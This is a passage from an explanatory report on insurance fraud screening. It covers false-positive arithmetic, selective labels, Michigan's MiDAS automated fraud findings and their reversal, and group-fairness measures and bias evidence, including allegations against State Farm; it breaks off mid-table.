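A policyholder can get a high fraud score because of a link in the data without having done anything wrong. When a screen flags claims widely, most of the people it flags are probably honest, because fraud is rare and even a small error rate across many genuine claims produces many false flags. The exact share is hard to establish because insurers seldom investigate the claims their screens pass. The best public figures for private insurance come from the Belgian claims study, and the best documented failure is a public benefit system in Michigan.

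### Why rare fraud produces many false positives

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues tested their BiRank-based model on a set of claims, about 1.8% of which were known frauds. One of their measures, top-decile lift, is the share of known frauds among the highest-scoring tenth of claims divided by the share in the whole set. The full model's lift was 3.824, so known frauds made up about 6.9% of the top tenth (3.824 × 1.8%). The table scales these results to 10,000 claims.

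| | Flagged (top tenth) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known frauds | 69 | 111 | 180 |
| All other claims | 931 | 8,889 | 9,820 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

By flagging the top tenth, the insurer would catch 69 of the 180 known frauds, or 38%. It would also flag 931 other claims, so about 93% of the flagged claims would not be known frauds.

Adding the network links improved fraud detection more than it reduced the flagging of honest people. With claim details alone, the lift was 2.137, and 1,000 flags would have included only 38 known frauds. With the links, they would have included 69, but the number of other claims flagged would have fallen only from 962 to 931.

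The threshold is part of the problem, because an insurer that flags 1,000 claims when only 180 are fraudulent would flag 820 others even with a perfect ranking. Flagging only the top 1% of claims would probably raise precision, but the insurer would miss more fraud.

The true precision could also be well below 7%, because the test set, with every investigated claim but only a sample of the rest, contained more fraud than the insurer's ordinary claims do. Across all its claims, the insurer formally investigated less than 1% a year and labelled fewer than half of those as fraud, so known frauds were less than 0.5% of the total. The effect on precision follows from a standard formula:

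precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the table, recall is 38% and the false positive rate is about 9.5% (931 of 9,820). With a base rate of 0.5%, precision falls to about 2%, so about 49 of every 50 flagged claims would not be known frauds. This figure is rough because the test set also contained too many claims that investigators had examined and cleared, which probably score higher than ordinary honest claims.

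Counting every uninvestigated claim as honest creates an error in the other direction, because some of the 931 were presumably frauds that nobody caught. If one in ten of them were fraudulent, precision in the test set would be about 16%, not 7%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Selective labels

Insurers know the outcome only for the cases that someone chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels. The 38% recall is therefore a share of known frauds, not of all frauds. If investigators never look at a certain kind of exaggerated claim, a model trained on their findings will tend to give such claims low scores, and the test will count those scores as correct. Honest customers who resemble the people investigators usually pick can get scores that are too high.

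In the Belgian data, the odds of an investigation were about four times as high when someone had called the police to the scene, with the other claim details held constant. But a call to the police did not significantly help to predict fraud. Investigators may have had good reasons to open those files, such as the seriousness of the crash, but a model trained to imitate their choices would refer many honest drivers for investigation.

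The share of investigated cases that end in a fraud label is called the hit rate. In the Belgian team's test year, investigated claims made up 4.9% of the sample and known frauds 1.8%, which implies a hit rate of about 37%. Roughly 63% of investigated claims therefore ended without a fraud label. The hit rate is much better than the 7% precision in the top tenth, but the two figures measure different things. The investigated claims were a far smaller group, and people had already judged them suspicious.

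Vandervorst and colleagues report that, between two periods at Allianz in Belgium, the share of investigated administrators labelled as fraudulent rose from 22% to 27%, and the share of investigated companies rose from 49% to 53%. These labels concern underwriting fraud, so they are weak evidence about motor claims. The number of cleared companies also exactly equals the number of cleared administrators in both periods (5,666 and then 4,277), which would be very unlikely if each came from separate investigations. If the cleared cases were paired or sampled, the percentages are not true hit rates.

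All of these figures also depend on who decides which cases are labelled as fraud. At the Belgian insurer, the company's own inspectors decided after an inquiry. If an inspector wrongly concludes that a customer lied, the case is recorded as a "known fraud". The model then learns from that mistake and looks more accurate when it makes the same one.

Abandoned claims are hard to classify. A fraudster may drop a claim when an investigator asks for receipts, but an honest person claiming £400 for a stolen bicycle may also drop it to avoid an interview. The Belgian data have three labels (fraud, not fraud and unknown), with no separate one for abandoned claims. Suppose an insurer investigates 100 claims, finds fraud in 20 and clears 60, and the other 20 are abandoned. Its hit rate is 40% if it counts the abandoned claims as fraud and 20% if it does not. An insurer that counts them as fraud could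 raise its apparent hit rate by making investigations so unpleasant that more people drop their claims.

### Wrong matches and innocent links

Record matching also has a base-rate problem. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is on a fraud register. A search finds all of these people but also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others, perhaps because they share a name and birth year with someone on the register. The search gives the correct result for 99.9% of applicants, but about half of the people it matches are not on the register.

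A false match can be harder to spot than an ordinary scoring error. If software adds his cousin's three injury claims to James Okafor's file, the handler sees a suspicious pattern made up of real claims. James cannot easily explain the extra claims if he doesn't know they are there.

Innocent links cause false positives even when every record is correct. The Belgian insurer's rule checks for links to known frauds, which customers of busy firms are more likely to have by chance. If 0.2% of claims were known frauds, scattered at random, a customer of a garage with ten claims, about the Belgian average, would have about a 2% chance of being linked to one. The chance would be about 41% for a customer of a broker with 261 claims, the average for brokers, and about 63% for a customer of the garage with 501 claims in the published excerpt. BiRank reduces this problem by weakening the suspicion that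 passes through busy parties, but a rule that checks only whether a link exists does not.

Shared addresses cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Housemates, successive tenants and residents of a hostel may have nothing in common except where they have lived. If a file omits flat numbers, forty households can look like one. Dates help, since a fraud that a previous tenant committed two years before the claimant moved in should count for very little. But the software can use dates only if the insurer has recorded when each person lived there.

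There seems to be no public estimate of how many flags result from wrong matches or innocent links. An insurer could produce one by recording why its handlers released each flagged claim.

### How Michigan's MiDAS system inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could make a finding of fraud without a human decision. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

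The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* alleged that MiDAS compared benefit claims with wage records from employers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS allegedly spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over every week, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Spread over thirteen weeks, this comes to about $462 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden income in every week of the claim.

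MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to answer within ten days. One question asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, but the questionnaire did not include the reason for the agency's suspicion. Certain answers led automatically to a fraud finding, as did a failure to reply. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The system reviewed claims from the previous six years, so a claimant might have returned to work long before the questionnaire was sent.

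The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. The claimants alleged that the agency regularly demanded between $10,000 and $50,000, and that it collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. Metro Times reports that the agency established nearly 27,000 fraud cases in the year after the launch, almost double the number two years before, resulting in nearly $57 million in penalties.

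Tasks from older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload, according to a September 2014 report by CSG, a contractor overseeing the project, quoted in Government Technology. These cases were more complicated partly because staff had to work with data converted from the previous system.

### The state's review and its error rate

The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from a first, partial review in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had by then re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent.

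The final review gives a better estimate because it covered all cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
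|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. It reversed findings that involved an investigator much less often than those made without one, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. It still reversed more than two in five of the findings that involved an investigator, so adding a person did not make the process reliable.

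According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. These cases were still false positives, because an honest mistake is not fraud and should not lead to a fourfold penalty.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding depended on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not, so some of the people it cleared may have been hiding income that nobody could prove. In another 15%, the agency reached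 the claimant and obtained new information, which it could have sought before accusing anyone.

*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), from Open Minds, reports that the state auditor found in 2016 that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this figure alone would exaggerate the error rate. The appeals system was also overloaded, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

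### Court rulings and repayment

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made this change binding (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

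Lawsuits for compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people in his position could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Here, that meant proper notice and a chance to be heard before losing property. Two of the dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case under it. An earlier ruling in the same case had required people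 to file within six months of losing their property.

Claimants in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* did less well. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to two agency supervisors. By then only four claimants remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices months or years before it took any money. The complaint had described people who received no warning, which was not true of these four but may have been true of others. The court held that no clearly established law had prohibited the documents the agency sent, without deciding whether they were constitutionally adequate.

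After the 2017 review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million it had collected. It then agreed to a separate $20 million settlement of the Bauserman case, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, which is an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed were not among them, probably in part because of the six-month limit.

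### How an insurer's screen differs from MiDAS

The 85% reversal rate doesn't measure how often private insurers are wrong, because MiDAS issued findings and penalties, whereas an insurer's screen normally passes a flagged claim to a handler. MiDAS also used fixed rules, including a mistaken way of calculating weekly income, rather than a model trained on past cases or a claims network. A state agency can take tax refunds and wages, while an insurer usually has to go to court to recover money it has already paid. But the constitutional right that Bauserman relied on protects people against the government, so a customer wrongly accused by a private insurer would need a different legal basis to sue.

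Insurers could still make some of the same mistakes, such as misreading a record, sending a letter to an old address or treating a missing reply as a sign of guilt. Their investigators may also trust the score too much, which would make their review a weaker safeguard than it appears. The public knows about the errors in Michigan because auditors, courts and members of Congress pressed a public agency to re-examine its cases. Private insurers rarely face a comparable review of everyone they have accused.

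### Checking a vendor's false-positive figure

A software vendor's promise to halve false positives would be meaningful only if recall stayed the same. With the same model, an insurer could roughly halve the 931 false positives in the table of Belgian results by flagging the top twentieth of claims instead of the top tenth, but it would then catch fewer frauds.

An accuracy figure of 98% would be even less informative. Only 1.8% of the claims in the Belgian test were known frauds, so software that never flagged anything would be 98.2% accurate.

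A fraud screen's measured precision can depend more on the choice of test cases than on the model. A hypothetical screen with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 30% would have a precision of about 74% if it were tested only on Allianz's investigated companies, of which 53% had a fraud label. Among all the companies in the data, only 0.34% had a fraud label in the same period, and at the same error rates precision would fall below 1%. The false positive rate would probably be lower among ordinary companies than among investigated ones, but a vendor who quoted the 74% would still give a very misleading impression of what happens when an insurer screens every company.

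To check a vendor's figure, an outsider would need the threshold, the recall, the base rate in the test, and a definition of confirmed fraud that specifies how to count abandoned claims. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues report most of this but give no rule for abandoned claims.

No insurer appears to publish the equivalent figures for a screen in use, including how many claims it flagged, how many of those a handler released, how many investigators cleared and how many the claimant abandoned. Insurers also don't appear to publish how long cleared customers waited for their money, or how much fraud turns up in a random sample of claims the screen passed.

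## How can a screen treat groups unequally without using race or ethnicity?

An insurer can leave race and ethnicity out of its data and still flag honest members of one ethnic group more often than honest members of others, usually unintentionally. Other data may correlate with race or ethnicity, or past investigators may have looked harder at one group. In a claims network, people can also come under suspicion because they share an address, a broker or a garage with someone already suspected.

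### Proxies

A proxy is a data item that carries information about a protected trait, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. Suppose a screen flags 8% of claims from postcodes with many past fraud findings and 4% of claims from other postcodes. If 60% of an insurer's Black customers and 10% of its white customers live in the heavily flagged postcodes, the screen will flag 6.4% of Black customers' claims and 4.4% of white customers' claims.

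Karanai Margan's *Unmasking Hidden Bias*, an American Academy of Actuaries article, lists occupation, education and credit scores as other data that lawmakers have restricted for this reason. Newer data can cause the same problem. A device that records driving might mark late-night trips or long commutes as risky, and those habits could correlate with race. These examples concern pricing, but a fraud screen can use the same data.

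Several reasonable warning signs can also together describe a particular group. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that treats new accounts and foreign customers as higher risks. International students often fit both descriptions. A motor insurer could similarly flag recent immigrants, who may have a new policy, no claims history and an address they share with several unrelated adults.

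Removing a protected trait does little when other data closely related to it remain. Kamalaruban (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, used artificial data to study payment fraud models and found that removing gender did not reduce bias. Resch (2025), in *Towards Fair AI Systems*, studied a model that an Austrian insurer uses to predict which claims will become much more expensive than expected. Removing gender and nationality barely changed the model's results.

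Multerer and colleagues separate a trait's direct effect on a model from its indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the flag rate when they change a customer's country but not the customer's behaviour. The indirect effect comes from behaviour that differs between countries. In one of their models, changing the country from the United States to another typically raised the flag rate by about half, almost entirely through behaviour. The calculation cannot show whether this increase is fair. Many people would accept an indirect effect from a customer's earlier claims, but fewer would accept one from the customer's postcode.

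### Past investigations as training data

Because of selective labels, a model can learn where investigators looked instead of where fraud occurred, especially if it counts uninvestigated claims as honest.

Suppose groups A and B each make 10,000 claims a year, of which 2% are fraudulent. The insurer investigates 1% of A's claims and 3% of B's, chosen at random within each group, and its investigators are always right. On average they find 2 frauds among A's 100 investigated claims and 6 among B's 300. Recorded fraud is then 0.02% of all A's claims and 0.06% of all B's. If a model trained on these records has a good proxy for group membership, it would rate B's claims as three times as risky.

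The insurer could discover the mistake by comparing hit rates, which are 2% in both groups. But this check works only if investigators choose claims at random and judge both groups equally well. If they wrongly labelled 5% of the honest claims they investigated in group B as fraud, they would record about 15 extra frauds and B's hit rate would rise to 7%. The insurer might then decide to investigate group B even more.

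### Feedback from flags to new labels

Campo and Antonio describe a "fraud detection cycle", in which insurers use investigation results to adjust their rules for flagging claims. If the insurer in the example divides next year's 400 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again investigate 100 claims from A and 300 from B. The gap will then continue indefinitely, even though the groups commit fraud equally often.

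The gap will grow if the insurer instead moves 50 investigations a year to the group with more recorded fraud. The table shows the expected results.

| Year | A: investigated | A: frauds found | B: investigated | B: frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 300 | 6 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 350 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 8 |

Investigators find eight frauds every year, so the insurer's overall results give it no reason to suspect a problem. By the third year, it is collecting no evidence about group A.

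Some evidence of a similar process comes from criminal justice. *COMPAS*, a risk score used in US courts, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), its bias comes mainly from biased data on rearrests, and using such systems increases that bias. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, much as fraud labels depend on which claims insurers investigate.

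An insurer has more control over its data than a court does, so it could interrupt the loop by investigating some claims at random and giving those results more weight in training. Insurers do not appear to publish investigation rates by ethnic group, so outsiders cannot tell how common such loops are.

### Group effects of guilt by association

People tend to form connections with others like themselves, so a network can reveal group membership even if no record mentions it. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used data from the social network Pokec in which the average user had about 17 links, fewer than one of them to someone from the other regional group. A model could probably guess most users' region from their links alone. Claims networks may be less divided than friendships, but a broker who speaks a minority language will attract customers who speak it too.

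This can greatly enlarge a small difference in recorded fraud. Suppose each broker in the example serves only one of the two groups and handles 261 claims, the Belgian average. After the first year, about 5% of group A's claims would share a broker with another claim known to be fraudulent, compared with about 14% of group B's. If the screen flagged every claim with such a link, four extra fraud findings in group B would lead to roughly 900 extra flags.

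BiRank would weaken these links because each broker has many claims. It gives much less protection to people who share an address, since an address may have only a few claims. If 0.2% of people have a known fraud on record, scattered at random, someone in a two-person household has a 0.2% chance of living with one of them. In a six-person household the chance is about 1%. Groups that tend to live in larger households would therefore get more suspicious links, even if their members were no more likely to commit fraud.

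Record matching gives extra points when two records share a rare surname, which can create false links. A surname can be rare nationally but very common in one community, so two unrelated neighbours who share it can look like the same person.

Insurers still have a reason to use these links. Campo and Antonio cite research suggesting that two-thirds of criminals work with others, and someone who wants accomplices may well ask relatives or neighbours. An insurer that ignored all such links would miss some of these groups, so it makes more sense to distinguish between kinds of link. An insurer learns something about two people's own conduct if they appear together in three crashes, but very little if they only use the same broker.

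### Three definitions of equal treatment

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, use insurance fraud to explain the main ways of measuring fairness. The authors are researchers at the insurer AXA. Three of the measures are particularly relevant to a fraud screen:

- Equal flag rates: the screen flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false positive rates: honest people in each group are equally likely to get a flag.
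- Equal precision: flagged people in each group are equally likely to be fraudulent.

These measures conflict when one group actually commits more fraud. Suppose groups C and D have 10,000 people each, with fraud rates of 1% and 2%. The table shows one result for C and three possible results for D.

| | C | D, same recall and precision as C | D, same recall and false positive rate as C | D, same flag rate and precision as C |
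|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 240 | 480 | 238 | 240 |
| Flag rate | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

With recall at 60% and precision at 20% in both groups, an honest member of D is twice as likely to get a flag as an honest member of C. This follows from the arithmetic:

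false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the screen flags no honest people. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping recall at 60% would require a more accurate screen for D. It would also make a flag much weaker evidence against a member of C than against a member of D, because precision would be 20% in C and 34% in D.

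In the last column, all three fairness measures are nearly equal for C and D. They can't match exactly because D has slightly fewer honest people, but the difference is tiny when fraud is this rare. However, the screen catches only 30% of D's frauds, half the share it catches in C. An insurer could reasonably decide that this is too low, but it would be choosing to catch more fraud by treating D's honest customers worse.

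A well-known dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. As Ruf and Detyniecki recount, the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that its scores had equal precision for both groups.

The false positive rate matters most to an honest policyholder because it is the chance of becoming a suspect without having done anything wrong. Insurers should report it as a ratio as well as a difference. The gap between 2.4% and 4.9% is only 2.5 percentage points, but it about doubles an honest person's risk. Van der Pol (2026), in *Detecting and mitigating bias according to the European AI Act*, notes Kamalaruban's warning that analysts miss many biases if they look only at absolute differences.

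### Why recorded fraud rates are not true rates

The C and D example assumes that we know each group's true fraud rate. An insurer knows only how much fraud it has found, which can be misleading, as groups A and B show. If C's true fraud rate were also 2% and the screen had flagged none of its undiscovered frauds, recall in C would be 30% instead of 60%. The screen would miss most of C's fraudsters while flagging D's honest customers twice as often as C's, and an insurer relying on its own figures would wrongly attribute the gap to higher fraud in D.

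Ruf and Detyniecki describe two possible starting assumptions. Either the recorded differences between groups are real, or the groups are alike and the records are biased. Past data cannot show which assumption is right if the same investigators produced all the labels. When labels depend on human judgement and cannot be made reliable, Ruf and Detyniecki recommend measures that do not use the labels, such as equal flag rates.

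A better solution is to investigate random claims from each group, with investigators who cannot see the claimant's name or the screen's score. This would be expensive because fraud is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fraud rates of 1% and 2% at the usual significance level, an insurer would need to investigate about 2,300 random claims in each group. It would also have to assume that investigators can recognise fraud, which is hard to guarantee for exaggerated claims.

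### Testing for bias without ethnicity data

An insurer that doesn't record ethnicity cannot calculate any of these measures directly. It can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, ask customers, or have another organisation do the comparison.

A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a customer's race or ethnicity from the ethnic makeup of people with the same surname and of the customer's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the customer's neighbourhood. The odds that the customer is Black are then (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 3 = 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

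Mistakes in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If the method put a random fifth of the honest members of each group in the wrong group, C's false positive rate of 2.4% would appear to be 2.9%, and D's rate of 4.9% would appear to be 4.4%. But mistakes that aren't random can make the gap look larger than it is, for example when a screen flags people because of their neighbourhood and the method also guesses their ethnicity from their neighbourhood.

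*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports a test that used billing postcodes to estimate card customers' ethnicity. The test found no statistically significant differences between groups in how much the most important data items influenced a fraud model. This is weak evidence of fairness, because postcodes are a crude guide to ethnicity and the test did not compare how often the model flagged honest customers in each group.

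Surveys avoid the need to guess customers' ethnicity, but those who reply may not be typical. Suppose an insurer flags 50 of 1,000 honest customers, and 30% of the unflagged customers answer its survey but only 10% of the flagged ones do. The false positive rate among those who reply would be 1.7%, although the true rate is 5%. If flagged customers in one group were especially reluctant to answer, the survey could hide a real gap between groups. Customers might also worry that the insurer will use their answers against them.

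A trusted third party, such as a statistics agency that already holds ethnicity data, could match the insurer's records with its own and return only the totals for each group, so the insurer would never learn any individual's ethnicity. But the matching would probably fail more often for people who move frequently or whose names appear under different spellings, and the screen may treat these same people worst. The agency might also have to withhold results for small groups to protect their members' privacy.

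Small groups are a problem for every method. Resch's test set had about 58,000 claims, but only 1,399 were recorded as coming from non-Austrians. None of those 1,399 had the large cost increase the model was meant to predict, so the model's recall for non-Austrians could not be calculated. More than a quarter of the claims in the test set had no recorded gender.

Another approach is to submit the same claim under different names or descriptions and see whether the result changes. This can reveal a direct effect, but it will miss most effects of postcodes and networks. CRA's *Beyond the binary* (2026) summarises an audit of more than 133,000 insurance claim evaluations by six large language models. Most of the disparities affected non-binary claimants and those whose gender was not specified, so an audit comparing only men and women would have missed them.

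### Correcting a screen, and the cost in accuracy

Developers can try to correct a bias by removing or reweighting links in the data, penalising the model during training for treating groups differently, or changing the threshold for one group afterwards. Most of these methods require information about group membership for at least some people. *Graph Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes FairGNN, a method that can work with limited information about group membership and might suit an insurer that has only survey answers.

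Recent experiments have tested corrections on networks, but none described here used insurance data. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, tried to identify Reddit and Twitter users who spread misinformation, and compared results for left-leaning and right-leaning users. Ye and colleagues used credit data and compared age groups. The table shows some of the results. The group gap is the difference in recall between the two groups, in percentage points.

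| Data and original model | Correction | Area under ROC curve, before and after | Group gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, VGOD | FairWalk | 0.72 → 0.67 | 47 → 30 |
| Reddit, CONAD | FairWalk | 0.61 → 0.52 | 6 → 3 |
| Credit, standard graph network | FairGNN | 0.74 → 0.70 | 12 → 7 |
| Credit, standard graph network | FairSIN | 0.74 → 0.72 | 12 → 0.4 |
| Credit, standard graph network | FairGSE | 0.74 → 0.75 | 12 → 3 |

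On Reddit, the most accurate detector also had by far the largest group gap, and FairWalk removed only part of it. Deleting political leaning from the data barely changed this detector's gap, from 0.472 to 0.471. *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement* (2024) similarly reports a 43-point gap for an accurate detector on Reddit, even after a correction.

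FairSIN's tiny gap on the credit data is misleading because the method put nearly everyone in the larger of the two outcome categories, including more than 99% of the people who belonged in the smaller one. A fraud screen could achieve the same kind of equality by flagging everybody or nobody. Ye and colleagues designed FairGSE to avoid this problem, and it reduced the gap without lowering the area under the curve. These results come from FairGSE's developers, so an independent test would be useful.

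Multerer and colleagues also found that accuracy and fairness do not always conflict. They tested three models on artificial bank transactions, with and without added data on countries and account behaviour. The model that improved most with the added data also depended most on a customer's country. But the most accurate model hardly improved and depended little on country, apparently because it had already learned enough from the pattern of transactions.

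*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) tested a method for predicting missing links and found that its fairness and precision varied with how strongly the network connected similar people. An insurer therefore cannot assume that a correction that worked on Reddit data will work on its own claims.

Resch's study used real insurance data, but its model predicted rising costs, not fraud, and did not use a network. The original model identified 13 of the 23 claims whose costs rose among men and 4 of the 10 among women, which is a worrying gap but a very small sample. Two of the corrections satisfied several fairness tests comparing men and women by flagging no claims, and another did so by flagging every claim. Resch concluded that the loss of performance made the corrections impractical for this insurer.

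The closest test on real fraud data comes from a Dutch telecom company, where Van der Pol tried to correct a model that predicts whether new customers will commit fraud. One method, which generated artificial cases to balance the groups, made both accuracy and fairness worse. Another slightly improved fairness with a small loss of accuracy. These experiments suggest that corrections can help, but they cannot be used to reliably estimate how much accuracy a motor insurer would lose by making its model fairer.

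### The actuarial argument and the replies

Insurers have traditionally argued that treating people differently is fair if their risks differ. Karanai Margan explains that an actuarially fair premium equals the insurer's expected payout, so customers with the same risk pay the same price. Charging everyone the same would make low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) notes that equal premiums across age groups can seem counterintuitive if some ages have more accidents.

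*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a related test for groups, in which men and women who pay the same premium should have the same expected loss on average. This is less demanding than actuarial fairness, because individuals within each group could still pay too much or too little. The equivalent for a fraud screen is that people with the same score should be equally likely to be fraudulent, whatever their ethnicity. On this view, group D's higher false positive rate is an unfortunate result of a real difference in fraud rates.

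One reply is that accuracy has never been a complete defence. Insurers once used race and gender to set prices because they believed both were strongly associated with risk. Karanai Margan recounts that many countries prohibited this despite the industry's appeal to actuarial fairness.

Insurers have much better evidence about losses than about fraud. A motor insurer learns the cost of claims on every policy it sells, but it learns about fraud mainly where it investigates. A group's higher recorded fraud rate may therefore reflect the insurer's past choices about whom to investigate. The actuarial argument is much weaker without random investigations to show that the difference is real.

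Paying a higher premium is also different from being treated as a suspect, because someone in a high-risk group who never has an accident still gets cover for the premium. An honest person who waits weeks for a payout because other people committed fraud gets nothing in return, except perhaps slightly lower premiums.

Karanai Margan recommends using only factors that customers control, such as how they drive. Many network links would fail that test, since customers can choose a broker but can't control who the broker's other clients are or what a previous tenant did. An insurer could argue that ignoring useful links raises premiums for honest people, including those in the communities that fraud rings exploit. That argument is reasonable for links based on repeated crashes involving the same people, but much weaker for links based on a shared postcode or a busy garage.

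## What evidence is there of discriminatory effects?

No court, regulator or independent auditor appears to have publicly found that a private insurer's fraud screen discriminates against an ethnic group. The best evidence about a named insurer is a survey in which State Farm's Black customers in the American Midwest reported slower payments and more paperwork than its white customers. The survey does not show whether software caused the difference. The evidence about public agencies is much stronger, because inspectors, researchers and journalists have been able to examine their records.

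The evidence falls into four grades. An allegation is an untested accusation. A statistical disparity is a measured difference between groups, which may have several causes. An audit tests a system's decisions directly. An official finding is a conclusion that a court or public authority reached after examining the evidence. The table gives the highest grade each case has reached.

| Case | What it concerns | Grade |
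|---|---|---|
| Kelly v. State Farm (Alabama) | Home insurance claims | Allegation |
| Huskey v. State Farm (Illinois) | Home insurance claims | Statistical disparity, but only an allegation about software |
| British motor premiums | Insurance pricing | Statistical disparity |
| Italian motor quotes | Insurance pricing | Audit |
| US tax audits | Choice of taxpayers to audit | Official finding |
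| Dutch childcare benefit | Choice of parents to investigate | Official finding |
| Swedish parental benefit | Choice of parents to investigate | Official finding |

### The accusations against State Farm

In December 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest US home insurer. Riian Wynn, a Black homeowner in nearby Evanston, joined her in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023). They want to represent Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

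Huskey reported hail damage to her roof in June 2021 and heard nothing for more than a month. The adjuster who came in August inspected only the inside of the house. After nearly four months, State Farm agreed to pay for internal repairs but not for the roof, which had leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms. She estimates she had 20 to 30 conversations with the company.

In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, both State Farm customers, claimed on the same day for similar damage. According to Wynn, State Farm asked her for documents, estimates and inspections that it didn't require from her neighbour, took about three months longer to handle her claim and covered less of the cost. Her claim took more than eight months and at least 50 contacts with staff.

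This comparison rules out some innocent explanations, such as a different storm or a different type of building, but one pair of claims cannot establish a pattern. The neighbour's claim must also have taken about five months, so State Farm does not seem to have fast-tracked it either.

Huskey and Wynn blame software and do not accuse State Farm's staff of racial hostility. The software allegedly separates "high touch" claims, which get more scrutiny, from "low touch" or "no touch" claims, which State Farm pays almost immediately. Huskey's original *Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleged that the software used biased records of past claims and proxies for race, including voice, physical appearance, location and browsing history.

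The claimants allege much of this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. State Farm lists many of these kinds of data on its website among the information it collects, but that does not show that it uses them to screen claims for fraud. It also licenses a system called Technology Analytics for Claims, which searches the text of claim files for possible fraud, though this could be a simple keyword search with no machine learning.

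### What the survey can show

The polling company YouGov surveyed 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in 2021. According to Carrier Management (2022), a racial justice centre at New York University's law school and the law firm Fairmark Partners produced the study. Both represent the claimants, so they had an interest in the result.

| | White policyholders | Black policyholders | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
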